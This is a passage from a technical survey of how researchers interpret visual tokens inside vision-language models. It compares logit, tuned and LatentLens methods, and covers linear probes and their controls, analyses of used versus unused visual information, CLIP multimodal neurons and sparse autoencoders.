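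The ranking is more reliable than the 68 percent figure, because the same lenient judge scored all three methods. The leniency showed in a control experiment where Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. Interpretability fell from 72 to 38 percent, and the remaining matches came from a few generic words, such as "upper," "background" and "outside," that suit many photographs. After 100 steps of ordinary caption training, when the connector had learned almost nothing, the figure was 12 percent. Most of the 68 percent probably reflects real content, since 65 to 75 percent of the matches named something visible in the box, but some of it would remain even if the visual tokens carried hardly any content.

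Fan and colleagues applied a much stricter test. For tokens that lie on a labeled object in a photograph, they checked whether the embedding lens returned exactly that label among its top five words. About 2 percent of these tokens passed at the input, and about 10 percent from the seventh layer onward. A token on a dog's ear that returns "fur" fails this test but passes the other one. Estimates of the share of readable visual tokens therefore range from 2 to 68 percent, depending on the references and on what counts as a match.

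When Krojer and colleagues retrained one connector with a different random seed, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of a token's five best-matching words stayed the same. The new words were similar in meaning, so it is safer to read all five together as a rough guide to the token's meaning than to rely on any one of them.

### Why the logit lens does worst

The logit lens, the most widely used of the three methods, performs poorly on average, but its results depend strongly on the layer. In all nine purpose-built models, it made fewer than a quarter of the visual tokens readable in the early layers. In the OLMo models, this rose to between 60 and 80 percent near the final layer. Neo and colleagues similarly found that object words appear at LLaVA's visual positions in the middle-to-late layers.

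Part of the problem is that the logit lens uses the output matrix, which serves to predict the next token. At a text position, the logit lens shows what the model predicts will come next, but a visual position has no next word to predict. Krojer and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains the printed word "couch." For that patch, LatentLens returned "couch," while the logit lens returned continuations such as "potato," which completes the phrase "couch potato" but doesn't describe the picture.

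In text models, the tuned lens adds a learned correction to the logit lens at each layer. It replaces $h$ with $h + Wh + b$ before applying the output matrix, where $W$ and $b$ are trained so that the word probabilities match those of the last layer. To test whether this also works for visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues trained a tuned lens on about 1.15 million of them for each of four models. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the judge found interpretable, averaged over layers.

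| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |

The correction made three of the four models less readable. One would expect this if the last layer's prediction at a visual position describes the patch poorly, because the tuned lens learns to reproduce that prediction.

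Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, changed the model instead of the lens. They found that maps made with the logit lens, which show how strongly each patch suggests a word such as "cat," often work badly on Qwen2.5-VL. They therefore added a term to its training. For a word $v$, the set $P'$ of patches that show the object, and the set $Q$ of all other patches, the term is

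$$L = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{s \in Q} -\log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big).$$

It rewards the model for giving "cat" a high probability on the cat and a low one elsewhere, and the maps became much sharper.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki attribute the poor maps partly to text mixing into the visual tokens. This is doubtful when the image comes first, because the visual tokens then can't attend to the question. More convincingly, they also argue that ordinary training scores the model only at text positions, so it doesn't directly train the model to keep visual positions legible. The new term does train for this, but maps from the retrained model can't show what the original held at the same positions.

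### Early visual tokens resemble words from the middle layers

LatentLens stores reference vectors from several layers, so it can also show which layer a visual token resembles most. In the model that joins OLMo to SigLIP, most of the best matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as one would expect. In other pairs they came from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six finished models.

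A plausible reason is that visual tokens reach the language model with context already mixed in by the vision encoder, whereas words start without context and the first layers have to add it. In this respect, a visual token is more like a word the model has already read in context. This would also explain why the embedding lens misses so much, since it compares visual tokens with word embeddings that have no context.

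Measured changes between layers fit this account. In the purpose-built models, the cosine similarity between a word's vector and its own starting vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. But the language models in these experiments were frozen, and a model trained on images can behave differently. In Qwen2-VL-7B, visual tokens started out most similar to word vectors from layer 4, and their similarity to their own starting vectors eventually fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

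Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that its visual tokens skipped the first layers of the language model. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the normal model. The early layers therefore seem to do little necessary processing of visual tokens, at least in this model and on these benchmarks.

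### Hubs in the larger models

LatentLens did much worse on two of the larger finished models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where only 33 to 35 percent of tokens were interpretable. The figure was 55 to 62 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 86 percent in Molmo-7B-D. Molmo-72B reached 78 percent, so size alone was never a good explanation. When the paper first appeared, though, the low figures could have meant that larger models represent images in a less word-like way.

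In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added an update that traces the drops to "hub" vectors, a few stored word vectors that had become the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. The drops therefore came from the comparison rather than the tokens. Visual tokens share a component that can cause this kind of failure because it favors the same word vectors for every picture.

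The remedy is to rescale both sides before comparing them. For each of the vector's dimensions $d$, compute the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ over a separate set of inputs, and replace

$$h_d \;\to\; \frac{h_d - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}.$$

Visual tokens and stored word vectors each get their own means and deviations. Subtracting the mean removes what all visual tokens have in common, and dividing by the deviation keeps a few highly variable dimensions from dominating every comparison. With this change, and with the same judge and images, the share of interpretable tokens stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent across all layers in the three models with the largest drops (the two above and Qwen2-VL-7B).

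This difficulty came from the tool, though it first looked like a property of images. Krojer and colleagues describe the correction as ongoing work and have reported its effect only on interpretability. It may also matter for the Mid-Layer Leap. When they joined Qwen2 to SigLIP, the best matches came from layer 16 no matter which layer the visual tokens came from, and a few hubs stored at that layer could produce the same pattern. They found no systematic sign that a few unusually large dimensions dominated the cosine similarities.

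### Do the words affect the answer?

A readable match does not show that the model uses what the match describes. Krojer and colleagues list this as a crucial limitation of LatentLens. They began testing it by deleting either the most interpretable 30 percent of tokens or an equal number of other tokens, but some models behaved strangely, and they left the results out. Their other data give little reason to assume that interpretability and use are closely linked. Models with a DINOv2 encoder, which learned from images without any text, were about as interpretable as the rest, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP encoders.

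Researchers who edit the vectors come closer to an answer. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, worked on captions that mention objects absent from the picture. They first used the logit lens as a detector. For an object $o$, they took the highest probability that the lens gave its name at any visual position $i$ and any layer $\ell$,

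$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; p_\ell(o \mid h_i).$$

This value tended to be higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* later applied the logit lens similarly to the image regions that a model attends to most, and could correctly decode the name of an object from them when it was in the picture.

Jiang and colleagues then removed unwanted objects with a method they call ProjectAway. They passed the object's name through the language model to get a text vector $t$, and changed every visual token for which $h \cdot t$ was positive:

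$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\, t.$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this stopped the model from mentioning a hallucinated object 86 percent of the time, but it worked only 6.9 percent of the time on an object that was in the image. When human labels identified which objects to remove, the hallucination rate fell by 23.3 percent in LLaVA and 41.3 percent in InstructBLIP, and the captions still mentioned the real objects. When the detector selected the objects instead, the rate fell by up to 25.7 percent.

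The direction $t$ clearly has some effect on what the model writes, but the size of the edit complicates the interpretation. With $\alpha = 1$, the new vector has no component along $t$. For LLaVA, Jiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 3.5$, which gives

$$h' \cdot t = (1 - 3.5)\, h \cdot t = -2.5\, h \cdot t .$$

Jiang and colleagues pushed the visual tokens well past zero along the direction for an object's name, which may suppress the word rather than just remove the evidence for it. Even so, more than nine in ten real objects stayed in the caption. They conclude that hallucinated objects leave a weaker trace in the visual tokens than real ones do. It also follows that most of what the model uses to name a real object lies outside that one direction.

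A more recent method finds better directions by studying how models read printed words. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, put random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads whose outputs most favored the right word. Disabling the top 10 percent of heads destroyed the model's ability to transcribe. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a patch showing a bird's wing, the model output "feathers," even though the patch contained no writing.

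Feucht and colleagues combined the selected heads into one matrix. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices with which a head reads a vector and writes its result, then

$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V,$$

and applying the logit lens to $Lh$ shows what the heads would say about $h$. They call this the verbalization lens, and it returns sensible words from layer 0. They set this against earlier work, including that of Venhoff and colleagues, in which images and language seemed to be separate in the early layers. The words were present all along, but in directions that the plain logit lens doesn't pick out. The verbalization lens is only slightly better at showing where an object is, and its scores for location are low in absolute terms.

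The same matrix can be run approximately backward. It turns the output vectors for two words into directions $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ inside the model, and the edit swaps one for the other:

$$h' = h - \lambda\, v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\lambda\, v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h \cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\lVert v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}.$$

Where the old concept is missing, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the edit has almost no effect. After a swap from "ant" to "iPod," Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish." In 256 photographs, these edits worked better than edits along the plain output vectors. They worked best with $\alpha$ above 1, perhaps because some information about the old object remains in directions that the lens does not capture.

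The iPod kept the ant's color, so the edit changed the object's name but not its appearance. A similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, described in the LessWrong post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, turned a Dalmatian into a "cat with black and white spots." Both results suggest that a visual token stores category and appearance at least partly separately, and that word-based edits mostly change the category.

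Feucht and colleagues also report that their lens beats LatentLens by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and roughly equals it elsewhere. That comparison dates from September 2026, before the correction for hubs, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B is one of the models that hubs affected. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better now.

The LessWrong post also gives a small, clear example of information that can be read from visual tokens but does not decide the model's answer. The model saw 39 pictures without a lamp and said yes every time it was asked whether there was one. Yet at the visual positions, the names of objects in the pictures had a median rank of 16 among 32,000 words, while "lamp" had a median rank of 111. When the question offered a choice between the lamp and the real object, 75 of 78 answers were right. The sample is tiny and covers one old model, but a plain logit lens showed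 the same separation, so the result does not depend on the newer technique in the post's title.

### What a list of words leaves out

All these methods return words, even when the most important information in a token is hard to put into a word. A token in the upper left corner of a picture may carry information about its position, but captions are unlikely to contain a word whose vector means "upper left corner." Texture, exact shade and the relation between two objects raise the same problem. The captions also add a bias, because people who describe pictures mostly name objects. Nouns made up 45 to 50 percent of the LatentLens matches, color words 3 to 6 percent, and words for shape or texture less than 1 percent, but these figures may reflect the captions as much as the tokens.

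Kitano and colleagues, whose independent component analysis of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 appeared in November 2026, avoid the vocabulary altogether. They put the vectors of all visual tokens from one layer into a matrix $H$, with one row per token, and look for a matrix $A$ such that the columns of

$$S = (H - \bar{H})\,A$$

are as statistically independent as possible, where $\bar{H}$ holds the average vector. Each column is an axis that gives every token a score. Words and labels come in only afterward, when the researchers interpret the axes.

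They used fixed rules to count object-selective and position-selective axes, but set no such rule for color. An axis is object-selective if more than half of its top 100 tokens lie on the same category of object, out of 74 categories. It is position-selective if the coordinates of its top 100 tokens have a standard deviation smaller than the width of one token, so the tokens come from almost the same spot in many pictures.

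The three models organize this information differently. Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three and became rarer toward the middle. They became common again in the late layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Position-selective axes became much more common in Qwen's late layers, where object axes were scarce, and stayed fairly rare in the other two models. A word-based lens would not have shown this rise in Qwen.

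The rules affect what these counts mean. An axis that responds to the whole left half of a picture carries information about position, but it fails the position test because its tokens are too spread out. The object test may be too easy because it does not require the 100 tokens to come from different photographs. The main analysis looked for 740 axes in 740 photographs, so an axis that responds to one picture with a large zebra could count as a zebra axis. This is a smaller worry because the published examples span several pictures, and the trends in Qwen also held with only 74 axes and with five different random seeds.

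Kitano and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The axes are not unique, and the percentages change with the number of axes. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast between them to any single design choice. A drop in object-selective axes doesn't mean the information is gone, because it may be spread over several axes. The researchers also did not edit the vectors, so it remains unknown whether the models use the positions and colors that these axes reveal.

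### Sentences instead of word lists

Newer methods for text models translate internal vectors into free text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that Patchscopes replaces a placeholder in a second prompt, such as a question mark, with a vector and lets the language model continue writing. The inserted vector can put the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, which makes the output less trustworthy. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a further step, training a language model to answer questions about the vectors inserted into its prompt.

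Applications of these methods to the visual tokens of a vision-language model are hard to find. The closest is *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), which trains such an oracle on the internal vectors of image generators. Using training data from 500,000 written prompts, the oracle learns to answer questions about the picture the generator will produce, such as the color of a letter. Its developers caution against selecting only some of a picture's patches, because this may discard information needed for a full description. The method is therefore better suited to describing a whole picture than to identifying what one token contributes.

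Visual tokens might be easier for free-text methods to describe than most internal vectors, because a vision-language model has already learned to write about them. Fan and colleagues in effect used the model as its own translator when they squeezed an object into a single patch and asked the model what it was. But a fluent model can also fill gaps with guesses. If it says that a banana is yellow, the color may come from the token or from what the model knows about bananas, and such a guess is harder to notice in a sentence than in a list of five words. A convincing test would need pictures that contradict the model's expectations, such as a blue banana.

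## Does the model use the visual information that a probe finds?

To look for properties that the word-based lenses miss, researchers can train a probe on labeled examples. For a property with $C$ possible values, a linear probe takes an internal vector $h$ and computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where the matrix $A$ has one row per value and softmax turns the $C$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no property, only the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ matters. Researchers freeze the vision-language model, collect vectors from pictures with known labels, and adjust only $A$ and $b$ to make the right labels probable. (The logit lens has nearly the same form, but its matrix comes from the model and needs no training.)

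If a probe correctly predicts the color of the man's shirt and of most other shirts in new pictures, then some directions in the vectors separate yellow shirts from the rest. But these directions may not encode yellow itself. If most yellow shirts in the data belong to construction workers, the probe could do nearly as well using a direction for hard hats. A probe can fail because the color is missing from the vectors or not linearly readable, but also because the researchers left out the token that carries it or trained the probe on too few examples.

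### How easily a probe fits noise

A probe can also succeed on its training examples without finding anything. Take 4,097 vectors of 4,096 numbers each and give each one a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by flipping a coin. A perfect probe needs

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This is a set of 4,097 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns, the entries of $w$ plus $b$. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that no 4,097 of them lie in one hyperplane, the equations have a solution whatever the labels. LLaVA-1.5-7B produces 4,097 visual tokens from just over seven pictures. With more vectors, a linear probe can't fit every labeling, but with 8,194 in general position it can still fit exactly half of the possible labelings.

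Accuracy on the training examples is therefore nearly useless, so researchers test on held-out examples, where a probe trained on coin flips falls back to 50 percent. Held-out examples still don't catch every shortcut. In a text experiment from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. Since the same words recur in the test sentences, a probe can do well on this control task by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

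On vectors from ELMo, an older text model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones. Its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3 percent, but it scored 92.8 percent on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity with some forms of regularization, which restricts what a probe can learn. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units or penalizing large weights worked, but dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the numbers during training, did not reliably help.

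The control score also depends on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a randomly initialized model, and accuracy dropped substantially. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. More bits are needed when extracting the property takes a complicated probe or many examples.

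Overfitting is also a problem for probes of text-only models, but the standard control for it gives each word type in a vocabulary a random label. Visual tokens have no word types, so researchers randomize the labels of whole examples instead. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles the labels of its images, and *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D. But a random label on one image doesn't help a probe predict the label of another, so even a very flexible probe should score near chance on held-out images. These controls can reveal duplicated images, but they are much weaker than the word-based control. A closer equivalent would group similar visual tokens and give each group a random label.

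*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a more convincing control, which changes the prompt but keeps the same images and labels. The text comes before the image, so the visual tokens can attend to it. A linear probe uses an object's tokens to predict whether the text refers to that object. Its accuracy starts near 50 percent in the early layers and peaks in the middle to late ones. With prompts that don't single out any object, accuracy stays at chance in every layer, whereas a visual shortcut would have worked with either prompt.

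### Which tokens, and which labels?

A part-of-speech probe reads one vector for each word, but a shirt may cover fifty visual tokens. One option is to average all the tokens in the image, which weakens the signal from small details. If $k$ of $n$ tokens carry a signal $s$ and the others carry none of it, the average contains $(k/n)\,s$. For a sleeve on 6 of 576 tokens, that is about 1 percent of the original strength. Averaging can also remove information about which color belongs to which object, so a yellow shirt with a blue hat may have much the same average as a blue shirt with a yellow hat.

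Researchers who know where the object is can average over its region instead. However, *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the visual tokens with the most effect on the answer often lie outside the target region.

A third option is to probe tokens one at a time. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) trains a separate probe for every position and layer to find out whether tokens specialize. Its probes have two hidden layers, and probes of this type had low selectivity on text. With so many probes, the best one can also score well by luck. If 576 useless yes-or-no probes are each tested on 500 pictures, the best will score about 57 percent, assuming their errors are independent. Researchers should therefore choose the position on one set of pictures and score it on another. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) looks at the best-performing image position,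 using the value vectors that attention heads pass on to other positions. On segmentation, the task of outlining objects, the readable information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply.

Tokens from the same picture are not independent examples. A thousand photographs give LLaVA 576,000 visual tokens, but only a thousand independent labels for the question "Is this indoors?" If researchers split the tokens at random, nearly every test token has neighbors from the same photograph in the training set, and the probe can succeed by recognizing a particular wallpaper. Researchers have to keep all the tokens from a photograph, and all the frames of a video, together in either the training set or the test set. The same problem arises in text with words from one document, though adjacent words usually differ more than adjacent patches of wall.

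Labels are also harder to get. Hewitt and Liang could use an established set of 45 parts of speech. Some visual properties, such as distance from the camera, can be measured, but texture and layout have no established set of categories, and even color is hard to categorize. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) merged 61 color names into 11, 50 materials into 15 and 20 shapes into 5. "Off white" became gray, "beige" became white, and "octagonal" became triangular. A probe trained on these labels learns the merged categories, even if the model divides colors and shapes differently.

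A probe may also be able to get the label from the text in the input. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the VALUE benchmark, was one of the first probing studies of models that combine images and text. Its probes scored only 53 to 59 percent at deciding whether a phrase and an image region belonged together, where guessing would score 50. They scored 93 to 94 percent at naming the type of a linked pair, such as "clothing" or "animals." But Cao and colleagues noted that the phrase itself may reveal the type, as "a guard with a white hat" does.

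### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, largely avoided the overfitting problem by using readouts that mostly need no training. They used four vision encoders, each joined to Vicuna by a trained connector, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then compared the answers read out from each encoder's vectors with the full model's answers.

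In three of their six tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four candidate points, labeled A to D. The model has to pick the one that matches, for example the same leg on a different animal. The direct readout computes the cosine similarity between the patch vector at the marked point and the vector at each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest similarity. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer, needed a trained component. Fu and colleagues also gave the full model a blank image to see how it would answer without visual information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the DINOv2 encoder.

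| Task | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Matching points across views or lighting | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Relative depth | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

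The readout outperformed the full model on every task with all four encoders. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was never the best model. Three more widely used models (Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL) showed the same kind of drop, even though their developers had trained the encoders for use in those models. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) reports related evidence from ordinary classification, where generative models do worse than the much smaller CLIP and SigLIP.

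The comparison in the table somewhat favors the readout. The researchers specify which five patches the readout compares and how, whereas the full model has to find the printed letters, interpret the question and work out a method. A gap between their results doesn't by itself show where the full model fails.

Fu and colleagues therefore ran three more tests. The direct readouts generally still worked on vectors from the connector and the language model's layers, so the information was not lost on the way, although there were some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding up to 10 trainable vectors to the prompt barely helped. They then fine-tuned one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples per task, each time with 16.7 million trainable parameters. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector.

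The last test is the most persuasive, because the encoder's output didn't change and the model learned to use it better. Fine-tuning also reduced a bias toward certain letters. For matching object parts, the total variation distance between the letters the model chose and the correct letters fell from 0.337 to 0.078, where 0 means that each letter appears as often in the model's answers as in the correct ones. Training the encoder or the connector instead raised the distance to about 0.39.

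### Sorting errors into missing and unused

Fu and colleagues compared average scores, but in October 2026 Veikherman and colleagues estimated what share of a model's errors occur even though the model contains the necessary information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs and gave them a list of allowed answers. They count an error as "unused" if their probe detects both the object and its correct color, material or shape, and as "missing" otherwise.

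For the value, the probe starts from the logit lens. At each visual token $i$ on the object and each layer $\ell$, it ranks all vocabulary entries. If the correct color is yellow and $T$ contains the words for the other allowed colors, the score is

$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{u \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_{\ell,i}(u) > \mathrm{rank}_{\ell,i}(\text{yellow})\big],$$

the share of competing words that rank below "yellow." The average over the object's tokens gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression decides from these numbers whether the color is there. It has one weight per layer, about thirty in all, so it has far less room to memorize than a probe with 4,096 weights. To detect the object, they used the attention from its name in the question to the visual tokens inside and outside its outline.

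The combined probe scored a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Its performance depended heavily on how the tokens were combined. For color in LLaVA, averaging over the object's tokens gave 0.96 on development data, while taking the maximum over the same tokens gave 0.56, barely better than guessing.

| Share of errors (percent) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
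|---|---|---|
| Information present but unused, estimate | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| Information present but unused, lower bound | 77.5 | 61.0 |
| Information missing, estimate | 15.6 | 30.0 |

The lower bound allows for an imperfect probe. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the information present, $m$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $q$ the probability that it finds nothing when the information really is missing. Errors with missing information contribute $q(1-\mu)$ to $m$, so

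$$m \ge q(1-\mu), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{q}.$$

Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues replaced it with the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing after they add enough noise to the object to weaken the signal without changing the right answer. For LLaVA, the published bound implies that this share was about 69 percent, since $1 - 0.156/0.69$ is roughly 0.775. They derived an upper bound in a similar way by blurring everything except the object. The blurring barely changed how often LLaVA's probe found the evidence (88.8 percent instead of 86.5), so the upper bound is about 97 percent, which rules out little.

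The lower bound holds only if the probe finds nothing at least as often when the information is missing as when noise hides the object. This condition could fail. If the model has recognized a table but not what it is made of, "wood" may still rank high at the table's tokens because most tables are wooden, and the probe would then wrongly find the information. Noise removes this clue because it hides the table too. If the probe correctly found nothing in only half of the cases with missing information, the lower bound would fall to 69 percent for LLaVA and 40 percent for Qwen. The conclusion that most errors involve unused information is therefore fairly secure for LLaVA and less so for Qwen.

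The merged labels may also cause the study to count disagreements about color names as unused information. If a model calls an off-white sofa white, the answer counts as an error, but a probe trained to label such sofas gray may still predict "gray" from the tokens. It isn't clear how many errors are of this kind.

To test their diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues also multiplied the attention weights from the question to the object's tokens by about 7.4 in every layer, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, and 12 percent of the other errors. The difference supports the probe, but most errors remained in both groups. The corrections in the second group suggest that the probe misses some evidence or that some answers became correct by chance.

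### Does readable mean known?

A probe can find information that a model does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with text models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training sentences were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one model's vectors with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for a model trained on mixed tenses. When training started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy on tense fell to roughly 60 percent, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors.

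Vision-language models like LLaVA have the same problem on a larger scale, because a probe on the visual tokens may only detect what the pretrained encoder learned. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the final layers. The paper confirmed this with activation patching, which, unlike probing, is a causal test.

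Defenders of probing can reasonably reply that the next layer could read whatever a linear probe reads, because attention heads and feed-forward layers both begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream. A successful probe therefore helps locate the fault by showing that the later layers had access to the information but did not use it properly. The fine-tuning results of Fu and colleagues fit this account, as does the higher correction rate where Veikherman and colleagues had found evidence. Causal tests can also mislead in the other direction, by missing information that the model can use. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that text tokens carry enough visual information to answer by themselves, but act as a secondary source while the direct route from the image is open. Removing such a backup may not change the model's answer.

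This reply justifies probing as a way to locate faults, but it doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe finds. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compares models with a linear classifier on their own visual embeddings and finds that most seem unable to outperform it on abstract reasoning tasks. For tasks about the meaning of pictures, activating existing pathways in the language model was enough to fix this, but complex relations required changes to its core weights. It is reasonable to say that in the first case the model already had the ability to use the information but didn't apply it, while in the second it had the information but lacked a way to compute with it.

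Even for a simple fact, a model's answer can depend on how the question is asked. The LLaVA model that wrongly said yes to every question about a lamp nearly always picked the real object when the question offered that object and a lamp as options. But a probe on visual tokens that precede the question would give the same result for both questions.

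## Do neurons and learned features stand for visual concepts?

A probe can only test for a property that someone has chosen and labeled in advance. Researchers can instead start from the model's own units, such as its neurons, and look for what activates each one.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept in several forms. For each neuron in an image encoder, they collected the pictures that activated it most, and they generated artificial pictures that activated it even more. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to pictures of the word "spider." (The image encoder receives only pictures, so the word has to appear as writing in the image.)

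Because such neurons respond to writing as well as objects, people can use writing to mislead the model. When Goh and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. So when a concept's neuron is active, we can't tell from that alone whether the picture shows the thing or only its name.

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues looked for similar neurons inside a language model. They joined an image encoder trained without text to a frozen language model, training only the linear connector between them. A neuron $k$ in a feed-forward layer always adds the same vector $u_k$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $a_k$, so researchers can read $u_k$ with the logit lens. Some neurons were active on pictures of a particular concept and added a vector that favored the matching word. Suppressing these neurons changed the captions, so the model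 used them, although it had learned them from text alone.

Schwettmann and colleagues could not read the connector's outputs as words, so they concluded that the translation from image to language happens deeper in the language model. The later LatentLens results weaken this conclusion, because Krojer and colleagues found readable matches at the input once they used better reference vectors.

### Written labels for attention heads

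It takes a lot of work to look through pictures for every unit. CLIP offers a shortcut, because its training makes an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $t$ comparable through their dot product. In work published in 2024, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this to label attention heads. The image vector is essentially a sum of what the layers have added, so they could split it into the contributions $c_{\ell,h,i}$ that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ brings in from patch $i$:

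$$v = \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{\ell,h,i} + r, \qquad v \cdot t = \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{\ell,h,i} \cdot t + r \cdot t,$$

where $r$ holds everything else, such as the contributions of the feed-forward layers. Each term $c_{\ell,h,i} \cdot t$ measures how much one head, reading from one patch, raises or lowers the match with a phrase. For each head, they searched a list of written descriptions for the ones that best accounted for how its output varies between pictures. Some heads got labels mostly about colors, others about shapes, places or numbers of objects.

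New labels are easy to try because each one only requires running another phrase through the text encoder, with no new pictures or training. But the search returns the best phrases on the list even when none of them fits. It also measures only what a head adds directly to the image vector, not what later layers compute from the head's output. The labels describe CLIP's single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA receives the patch vectors.

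### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Unlike the Spider-Man neuron, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. As *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, so the directions can't all be at right angles.

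Suppose a model has two neurons but needs to represent three concepts. It could use the directions

$$d_{\text{yellow}} = (1,\,0), \quad d_{\text{shirt}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_{\text{dog}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

A lemon that contains "yellow" at strength 2 gives the vector $(2, 0)$. Although the three directions have simple names, the first neuron's activation rises for yellow and falls for both shirts and dogs, so nobody could name the neuron from its examples.

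Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for such directions without knowing them beforehand. It computes an activation for each of many features and rebuilds the original vector from the active ones:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k\, d_k,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

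The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second favors using few features. TopK autoencoders replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

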